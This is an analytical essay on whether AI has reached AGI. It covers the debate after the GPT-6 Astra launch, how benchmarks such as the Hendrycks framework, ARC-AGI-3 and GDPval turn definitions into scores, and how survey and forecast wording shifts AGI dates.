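OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The same day, he suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but added "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

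When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). The Indian newspaper Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. OpenAI's president was therefore giving his own opinion at an official event on 3 September, though several headlines reported this as a company announcement.

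Under the October 2025 terms, lawyers might have argued over whether the statement by OpenAI's president, "I think we're there", amounted to a declaration of AGI by the company. If it did, the panel would have had to meet, and 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on its verdict. By September 2026, the same statement had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

In giving his reasons, Brockman particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than any human. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* (2026) also quotes him as saying that such models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for a century and could speed up the economy. Forlini reports that he had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but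 now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

Brockman was less definite about which model counted as AGI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), recorded before the launch. He thought OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one. This is a prediction about how people will use the word, much like Shane Legg's expectation that people will eventually just call these systems AGI. Brockman's prediction could come true without anyone showing that Astra meets the Charter's definition.

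The evidence that Astra met the Charter's definition was mixed. Business Standard splits the definition into breadth and autonomy, and judges that Astra went further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. But Astra scored only about 41 percent on a test of automating multi-step workflows. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out in *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) that OpenAI's launch materials had no result for GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs, so a high score wouldn't have proved that Astra met the definition, but it would have been more relevant to the Charter than results in mathematics or hacking.

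### Altman on the term

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been trying to play down the term AGI for some time. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that it had become "a very sloppy term". *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold* (PYMNTS, 2025) reports his reason, which was that he could find people who would call each of the five levels on OpenAI's progress scale AGI. He hoped the levels would show the state of the technology better than a yes or no could. That August, after the launch of GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", in an interview described in Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025).

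Days before the Astra launch, he went further on the podcast Sources, calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to the Australian magazine Information Age. He also thought AGI was "sort of" here, or close, but saw no significance in declaring it. He said people at OpenAI talked more about a continuous climb towards superintelligence than about whether they had reached AGI.

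Altman and Brockman agreed that the boundary was blurred. Altman thought this made the question unimportant, while Brockman thought it allowed him to say that OpenAI had probably crossed the boundary. Altman's position is easier to defend, because a claim to have passed a line conveys very little if nobody can say where the line is. But it is an awkward position for OpenAI, whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

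### Agreement and objections

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. He did not define the term. He had already said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, so Astra can't be what first persuaded him. OpenAI also depends on Nvidia's chips. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) by the market research firm Forrester.

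Marcus's complaint about Huang's post is fair, since a three-word post contains nothing anyone can check. Forrester criticizes Marcus too. Marcus had helped write a published definition of AGI, but in this argument he used ten requirements from a bet he had made, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. Forrester concludes that AGI has arrived in a barely competent form. If critics keep raising the threshold as systems improve, their denials become as hard to test as Huang's announcement.

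Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This would be a strong objection under Legg's definition of minimal AGI, because a single such failure disqualifies a system. It is much weaker under the Charter's definition, which is only about economically valuable work. Walsh also doubted that any one test could establish generality. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle benchmark that Brockman had publicised, also declined to call Astra AGI.

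Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized OpenAI's definitions. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold could change even if the AI did not. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which she thought leaves the human standard as undefined as the Charter does. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unproven, but not to call it false, because without a stable definition nobody can show that Astra falls short either.

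Some academics had reached a conclusion like Brockman's well before Astra. In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment arguing that existing AI systems already qualified as AGI, which would mean that AGI arrived before Astra. The comment argues that we call individual humans generally intelligent even though none of them is perfect or can do everything, so it would be inconsistent to demand more of a machine. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who insists that one system match Einstein at physics and Picasso at painting. It is a weaker answer to Legg, who asks only for what people can typically do.

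### Did the amendment prompt the claim?

The companies removed the AGI condition on 27 April, and Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days later. Tech Trenches invites its readers to "Read the two dates together", and they could easily infer that OpenAI waited until the claim was safe to make.

If OpenAI had wanted to declare AGI to escape its payments, its financial incentive was mostly to do so before the April amendment. Until then, it stood to save billions of dollars if it made the declaration and the panel agreed. After the amendment, a declaration no longer saved it anything.

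OpenAI also had reasons to wait. A declaration under the old terms might have started a dispute with a company that owned more than a quarter of OpenAI, and the panel could have rejected the claim. From May onwards, an executive could make the claim without either risk. The dates fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that OpenAI launched a much better model in September and its president was excited about it.

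In February 2026, while the panel clause was still in force, Altman told Forbes "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). A few days later he said he had meant this as a "spiritual" statement, not a literal one, and that many medium-sized breakthroughs were still necessary. The clause did not stop Altman from talking loosely about AGI, though it may be part of why he retreated. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, disagreed that AGI was anywhere close, according to *Latest Analysis*, a third-hand account of the Forbes article. Each man's view matched his company's interest under the contract, but each could also have been sincere.

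Walsh suggested another motive, telling Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to make impressive claims, but it had the same reason before April. Establishing why Brockman spoke as he did would require internal messages or testimony, and neither is public.

This is also a single contract, between two companies with an unusually complicated relationship. Another pair might have agreed on a private set of tasks and a pass mark, and kept to them. The case is still informative because OpenAI and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and could pay for any expert advice they wanted, yet they ended up with a date and a cap instead of a workable definition. They never found out whether an expert panel could have settled the question, because OpenAI made no formal declaration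 for the panel to judge.

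## Tests that turn a definition into a score

If OpenAI had formally declared AGI under its 2025 contract, the expert panel would have needed tasks to set, a way to mark them and a passing score. Researchers have built several tests that provide some of these. Each test's designers must decide what a definition leaves open, such as how much weight to give memory compared with mathematics. Those choices can change a system's score by as much as the difference between GPT-4's score and GPT-5's.

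### A well-educated adult in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Gary Marcus, who disputed Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd says the paper improved on Google DeepMind's 2023 grid by listing specific abilities instead of a vague "wide range" of tasks.

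The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it from about a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which scores rise and fall together across people. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities, made each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and defined 100% as AGI. The table gives their scores for two OpenAI models, out of ten.

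| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Everyday physics, history, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
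| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising and generating images, mental rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, simple sums, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

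Each step from the definition to these numbers loses part of the meaning of "well-educated". In science, for example, a system earns one of two points if it is proficient in physics, chemistry or biology, and both if it is proficient in any two. A top mark in the American Advanced Placement exams, which high-school students take in college-level subjects, is enough to show proficiency. A system that knew no biology could therefore get full marks for science, and one that could do original research in all three subjects would get no more.

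A human test may also measure something different in a machine. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can use a short recall test to infer something about abilities it doesn't cover. An AI might pass the same test because its training data contained similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to guard against this, and they usually treat a good score on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient.

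The human standard is also more demanding than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the test, which takes more than a college degree. A blind historian could score at most 90%, and less after losing points on the visual parts of other domains, but few people would doubt that she was generally intelligent. A score below 100% is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence in the everyday sense.

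Hendrycks and colleagues describe the abilities, give examples and invite anyone to grade a system using the best tests available at the time, instead of publishing a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for companies to train their models on the answers, but two graders could give the same system different scores. In August 2026, the framework's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for the systems that people were calling AGI by September.

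### How the total depends on the arithmetic

Adding up the points lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory would score 90%, although it would forget every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. But they also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, which is an argument against adding up the points at all.

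The geometric mean is stricter than the arithmetic mean. It multiplies the ten scores, as fractions of the human level, and takes the tenth root. For GPT-5 the product is 0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3. The zero for memory storage makes the whole product zero, so GPT-5's score falls from 57% to 0%.

If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to 30% of the human level and nothing else changed, its simple total would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%. The choice of scoring rule therefore determines whether a partial solution to the memory problem looks like a barely noticeable gain or most of the progress so far.

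Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for stricter rules of this kind because human abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs somewhere to store what has been learned. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. The formula raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak domains even more than the geometric mean does. Fourati averages the results over the range from −1 to 1.

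| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary mean, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric mean, with each zero replaced by 1% | 9% | 39% |
| Fourati's average over many rules | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the scores above add up to.)

The third row shows how fragile the strict rules are. Fourati avoids multiplying by zero by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, about one millionth of the human level, and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. That figure depends heavily on the replacement. With a thousandth of the human level, the published scores give 31%, and with a hundredth they give 39%. We couldn't determine by experiment which replacement is right, because GPT-5 showed no measurable ability where it scored zero.

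Fourati points out that his 24% for GPT-5 is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because there is no reason why an average of ten abilities should match a share of puzzles solved.

A strict rule can also be harsher on a machine than we would be on a person. GPT-5 earned full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgement. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within each domain, zeros like these reduce GPT-5's auditory score from about 60% to almost nothing. Many well-educated adults can't keep a beat, but we don't conclude from this that they can't hear.

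Scores are capped at the human level, so a system gets 100% under any of these rules only if it has full marks in every domain. The choice of rule therefore doesn't affect which system reaches 100% first, but it does affect how close a system seems to be, and therefore predictions of when one will get there. A straight line through the published totals for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reaches 100% early in 2029. Under the geometric mean, both models score zero, so there is no trend to extend.

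### Weights and memory

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that can't retain anything lacks something essential to intelligence. His alternative weights depend partly on how strongly each ability is associated with general intelligence in people, and partly on whether other abilities depend on it. In his example, reasoning counts for 14%, speed for 6% and long-term memory storage for 7%.

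Applying these weights to the published scores raises GPT-5's total from 57% to 64%. Reynolds's main complaint was that equal weights are too lenient on systems without memory, but his own weights penalize them less. This is probably because the human statistics measure differences between people. Almost everybody can form new memories, so this ability does little to explain why some people score higher than others, even though a person without it would be severely disabled. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and wants researchers to replace them as evidence from AI systems becomes available.

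His second objection is stronger. A model might score 70% on reasoning one day and only 30% on similar problems in a new session the next day, but a one-off test would record only the 70%. Reynolds would therefore repeat tests under changed conditions, check whether the system still knows what it was taught several sessions ago, and see whether it makes fewer mistakes when it can correct itself. These checks would catch what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", where a strength hides a weakness. For instance, a model that can take in a very long text can appear to remember last week's work if somebody pastes in the records each time.

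Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded that their weights were one reasonable choice among many. In 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers proposed a ten-faculty profile with no total score, which would avoid the argument about weights but also leaves the profile without a pass mark.

### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system learns something unfamiliar rather than how much it already knows. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, launched it in March 2026. It consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it.

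*Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that when the test launched, every leading AI model scored below 1% while people scored 100%. Less than six months later, on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup.

The two setups use different "harnesses", the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it carries over from one step to the next. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could write notes and keep the ones it chose. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read. Losing a half-formed idea between moves hurts performance in a game whose rules the player has to work out gradually. This probably explains much of the gap.

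If ARC Prize had set a pass mark of 90%, Astra would have passed with the Provider Adapter and failed with the Standard harness. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models because the harness is the same for all of them. The Provider Adapter score may be a better guide to what Astra can do when people use it with OpenAI's own software. It is arguably also a fairer comparison with people, because the adapter lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, as human players do. However, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers were unhappy that the headline score relied on software unavailable to OpenAI's rivals.

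The 99.9% figure comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A draft that OpenAI gave journalists beforehand had 98.6%. OpenAI also changed Astra's published hallucination rate, which measures how often it invents facts, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who study AI at Stanford University, attributed the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different instructions or software in search of the best score. The change from 98.6% to 99.9% matters little for judging Astra's abilities, but it would matter a great deal in a contract or bet with a 99% threshold.

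Even the lower score is remarkable, because every model had failed this test in March. With the more favourable setup, Astra beat the human benchmark for efficiency on 96% of levels and took about half as many actions as people did. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. These games require a very similar skill, so that part of GPT-5's profile is probably out of date as a guide to the newest models. However, adaptation is worth only one point in a hundred in the Hendrycks framework.

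Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said ARC Prize was not claiming that it was AGI. When the foundation launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The games are closed, meaning they contain everything the player needs, and deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A new employee can't count on either condition at work. Failing these games was good evidence against AGI in March, because ordinary people can learn them. Passing them removes that objection but doesn't show whether Astra can remember a client for a month or notice that its instructions are mistaken.

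ARC Prize's records of models' reasoning can help explain the models' scores. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff compared two earlier models' recorded reasoning with a winning strategy for each public game, used AI tools to look for where the models went wrong, and checked the findings by hand. This kind of analysis can distinguish a model that misunderstood the rules from one that understood them but planned badly, even if both have the same score.

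### GDPval: tasks from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval is the test closest to the definition of AGI in the company's Charter, because its tasks come from 44 occupations. OpenAI gave no GDPval result at the launch of Astra, the model that Greg Brockman associated with the AGI era. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, and Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower on the second edition of that test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

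That doesn't show that Astra falls short of the Charter's threshold, because a ranking compares AI systems with each other and the Charter compares them with people. The ranking could be the same whether all of the systems on the list are better than human professionals or none are.

Even a system that outperformed professionals on most of the tasks would have shown only that it can do separate pieces of work that somebody else had already identified and described. An accountant also has to notice that a client's figures look odd, decide whether to call the client, and remember the answer next year. The AI accountant imagined earlier, which couldn't learn on the job, might still do very well on single tasks.

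Errors also accumulate when one task depends on another. If a system gets each task right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 tasks in a row without an error only about 36% of the time with nobody checking its work. A person with the same success rate on single tasks could do much better on a whole project by spotting and correcting mistakes along the way. Testing for this would require giving the system whole projects, which take longer to run and are harder to mark.

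*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under different kinds of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It finds that the claim passes only under definitions based on task performance and fails under those based on human psychology or on learning new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI is actually replacing labour, which GDPval doesn't provide. One researcher chose the definitions and scored them alone, so others might place some of them differently. Still, the comparison illustrates why a better score on one test can't settle an argument with someone who prefers a different test.

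### Does every definition depend on a choice of tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues mathematically that calling a system "AGI" means nothing until we specify what it is being tested on. The paper treats AGI as a relationship between a system and four other things: a set of possible tasks, a distribution that determines how often each kind of task comes up, a measure of performance, and a limit on resources such as computing power and time. A system must then meet nine requirements. The simplest, breadth, is performing well enough on a large enough share of tasks drawn from the distribution.

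Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. For example, a system might succeed at everything except tasks that require it to remember something for weeks, which it always fails. If the pass mark is 90%, the system passes with 95% when memory tasks make up 5% of the test, but fails with 85% when they make up 15%. The disagreement between Reynolds and Hendrycks over weights is a practical example of the same problem.

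The theorem is correct, and it rules out any claim that a system is AGI "in general" because it has a high average. Majumdar also draws several stronger conclusions that his mathematics supports less well.

He says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make a system lose its AGI status. His proof actually requires a change larger than the share of failures that the test allows. Suppose the test allows 10% failures and the system fails at 4%. Any change that affects less than 6% of the distribution leaves it with a passing score. Only a system that is right on the pass mark can fail after a tiny change, so a sensible examiner would require a margin. (A later theorem, about robustness, has a more basic error. One step in its proof is valid only if the test allows no failures at all.)

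Another theorem states that a system's worst average score, over all possible distributions of a finite set of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar concludes that no definition based on average performance can be independent of the distribution. But his theorem also implies that a system which passes *every* task will pass under every distribution. This standard is very demanding but coherent, and Shane Legg's test for minimal AGI already uses something like it. A single failure disqualifies a system, so he doesn't need to decide how common each task is. The weights in the Hendrycks framework stop mattering at a score of 100% for the same reason. Majumdar's argument still applies to the choice of tasks, which Legg and Hendrycks both have to make.

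Majumdar also proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every AI, whether it is AGI by inspecting its description. He relies on Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in logic about what programs can determine about other programs. Even if the theorem applies to AI systems with limited resources, it rules out only a method that works for every possible system. Examiners usually need to judge one system at a time, and they can run it on every task if the list is finite and each task has a time limit.

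Examiners don't need to run every task. If they draw 300 tasks at random from an agreed distribution and the system succeeds at all of them, they can be about 95% confident that it would fail at fewer than 1% of tasks from that distribution. Majumdar shows that no finite sample can settle the question for all distributions at once, but a contract or a forecast needs an answer for only one distribution.

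He calls AGI timelines "category errors" when they leave out the tasks and the method of evaluation, because there is no single event at which a system becomes AGI. This criticism applies to "AGI by 2028", but not to a prediction that names a test and a score for it.

### What a date would need from a test

Anyone checking whether AGI had arrived by a given date would need a fixed set of tasks, a pass mark and a judge, and none of the three tests provides all of these.

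| Test | Are the tasks fixed? | Score that counts as AGI | Who judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks framework | No, only the abilities | 100% | Anyone |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | None | ARC Prize |
| GDPval-AA | Within each edition | None in the ranking | Artificial Analysis |

If the tasks are fixed years in advance, developers who know what is in the test can train for it, and the test can become too easy long before the date arrives, as ARC-AGI-3 nearly did in six months. One solution is to write the tasks now, keep them secret and leave them with a third party until the system is tested. The rules would also have to specify the harness and the budget. ARC Prize reports that Astra's 62.7% cost $26,000 to produce, and people who would accept that score as evidence of ability might not accept it as evidence that AI can replace an employee.

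With a pass mark of 100%, nobody needs to agree on weights, but a system could miss the date because it was poor at drawing circles with a mouse, which is one of the Hendrycks framework's tests of speed. A lower mark is more realistic but requires agreement on weights. A compromise would be to require 90% overall and at least 70% in every domain, so that a system without memory would fail however good it was at mathematics. The people setting the rule need to agree on it before they see the results, as forecasting platforms try to do when they write the rules for a question.

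The judge has to be independent of the company that built the system and willing to give a verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues let readers decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable, which works for a research paper but would not settle a bet. ARC Prize runs its own tests and publishes results that companies may not like, so it could plausibly serve as the judge. However, it has said that even a perfect score on its test would not prove that a system is AGI.

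## Surveys and forecasting questions: how wording moves the date

The threshold used to define AGI in a survey can move the resulting date by decades. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which has asked AI researchers about the same two thresholds in four surveys since 2016.

### Two questions about nearly the same event

The first threshold is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second is full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading venues. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and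 of full automation by 2116, the two dates that Sarma and colleagues cite.

Each researcher saw only one of the two questions, chosen at random. There were 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation. Random assignment should have produced two groups with similar opinions, so the 69-year gap must come from the questions.

The two dates should be close together. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do the surgeon's job. Fitting those tasks together is itself a task, so HLMI covers that too. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the time employers would need to bring in the machines should not explain the gap, although some respondents may have ignored the instruction.

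The comparison is not a clean experiment because the questions differed in more than the wording of the threshold. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all jobs, the other group estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

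A second random split in the same survey does much better at isolating a single cause, the format of the question. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. With an identical definition of HLMI, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34 years away. That 17-year difference is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the combined date moved 13 years earlier over a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

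The published date of 2047 combines both formats. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Respondents can disagree very widely about the date, and surveying more of them makes the combined estimate more precise without reducing that disagreement. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range of individual answers and, with less confidence, pooling the HLMI and full-automation results. Pooling makes sense if both questions are about the same event, but it would hide the best evidence that the wording matters.

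The gap has appeared in every round.

| Survey | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the December 2024 round only in September 2026, when its newest dates were more than 18 months old, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) points out. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. It's hard to see what news about AI could have justified both changes.

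The abbreviation HLMI is ambiguous too. In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stood for "human-level machine intelligence" and only required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used it for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which leaves out physical work. The median forecast in its survey about progress in 2025 was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. A headline comparing "HLMI by 2030" with "HLMI by 2042" would be comparing different thresholds as well as different groups of people.

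### Metaculus: two lists of requirements

The forecasting website Metaculus tries to avoid such ambiguity by giving each question resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. It has run *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* since January 2020, alongside a harder question about the "first general AI system". Each question sets four requirements, and a single system has to meet all of them.

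| Question | Requirement | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly general AI | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize | Probably within reach, but the Loebner contest no longer runs |
| | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Met |
| | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten past papers in the training data | Score met; outsiders can't check the training data |
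| | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Unconfirmed |
| First general AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine | Unconfirmed |
| | Control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions | Unconfirmed |
| | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Average met; the minimum for each subject is less certain |
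| | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Probably within reach |

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The harder question's version also lets participants exchange images and audio files, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site.

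Current systems do best on the exam-like requirements. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in the Hendrycks framework, and AI has since contributed to much harder proofs. The Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, is a better test of what remains. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can learn unfamiliar games quickly, but Astra played those games one move at a time, and Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps.

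In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the first weakly general AI system was 21 October 2027. It moved to 2 May 2027 by mid-July 2025 and 19 April 2027 at the end of August, then back to 17 October 2027 by late October. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI gave 23 August 2028. The forecast for the harder question has moved much less. It was July 2032 in February 2025, September 2032 in March 2026 according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in the July 2026 list.

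The median forecast for the easier threshold moved 16 months later in under a year, during a period of rapid progress. The passage of time alone could account for this, even if forecasters became no more pessimistic. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance of arrival before 9 January 2026. When that date passed with the question still open, that 25% was ruled out, and the remaining 75% had to be scaled up to 100%. The new median would be the date at which the original cumulative probability reached 62.5%, halfway through the remaining 75%. That date falls between April 2027, when the original cumulative probability reached 50%, and June 2030, when it reached 75%. The later forecast of August 2028 is within that range.

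The criteria may also delay the date for reasons unrelated to ability. Metaculus asks when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so someone has to run the tests. Few laboratories have a reason to pay for testing on a 1984 Atari game or to revive a discontinued chatbot contest. The question could therefore stay open because nobody has run the tests, even if Brockman is right that the AGI era has begun by his standards.

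The forecast dates for the two questions are about four years apart, a much smaller gap than in the AI Impacts surveys. Metaculus forecasters can see both questions, with the requirements written out, and can notice if their answers conflict. Each AI Impacts respondent answered only one of the two questions compared in those surveys.

### A demanding standard and a hidden condition

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms top-tenth professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates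 of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, based on answers from April and May 2026.

These medians apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. FRI first asked how likely that was, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would therefore put the overall probability of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. Among the experts, a quarter of the conditional probability fell before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. If this expert's answers matched those figures too, her overall probability would reach 50% between 2050 and 2065. Comparing 2050 with a Metaculus median without mentioning the condition makes the panel seem to expect AGI sooner than it does.

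FRI asked when more than half the panel would agree that a system had met the definition, rather than when a system would meet it. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by ten years of argument, should answer 2050. The public argument over Astra suggests that such a delay is possible, although a detailed definition should shorten it.

Asking people to predict a vote has already caused one mistake. In an earlier round, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose a "rapid" scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. FRI's report presented this as a simple probability and corrected the wording after criticism, as *Introducing LEAP* records. The two can differ greatly. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

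FRI's threshold looks easier to reach than HLMI in several respects. It leaves out physical work, exempts a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and lets the AI cost more than a person. An AI that did every task better and more cheaply than even the best workers would meet it almost automatically, once it was on sale and the panel had noticed it. Yet the panel's date is eight years later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in December 2024. The definitions can't explain a difference in that direction, so it must come from the people surveyed, the question format or the condition about agreement.

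### What 77% of AAAI respondents preferred

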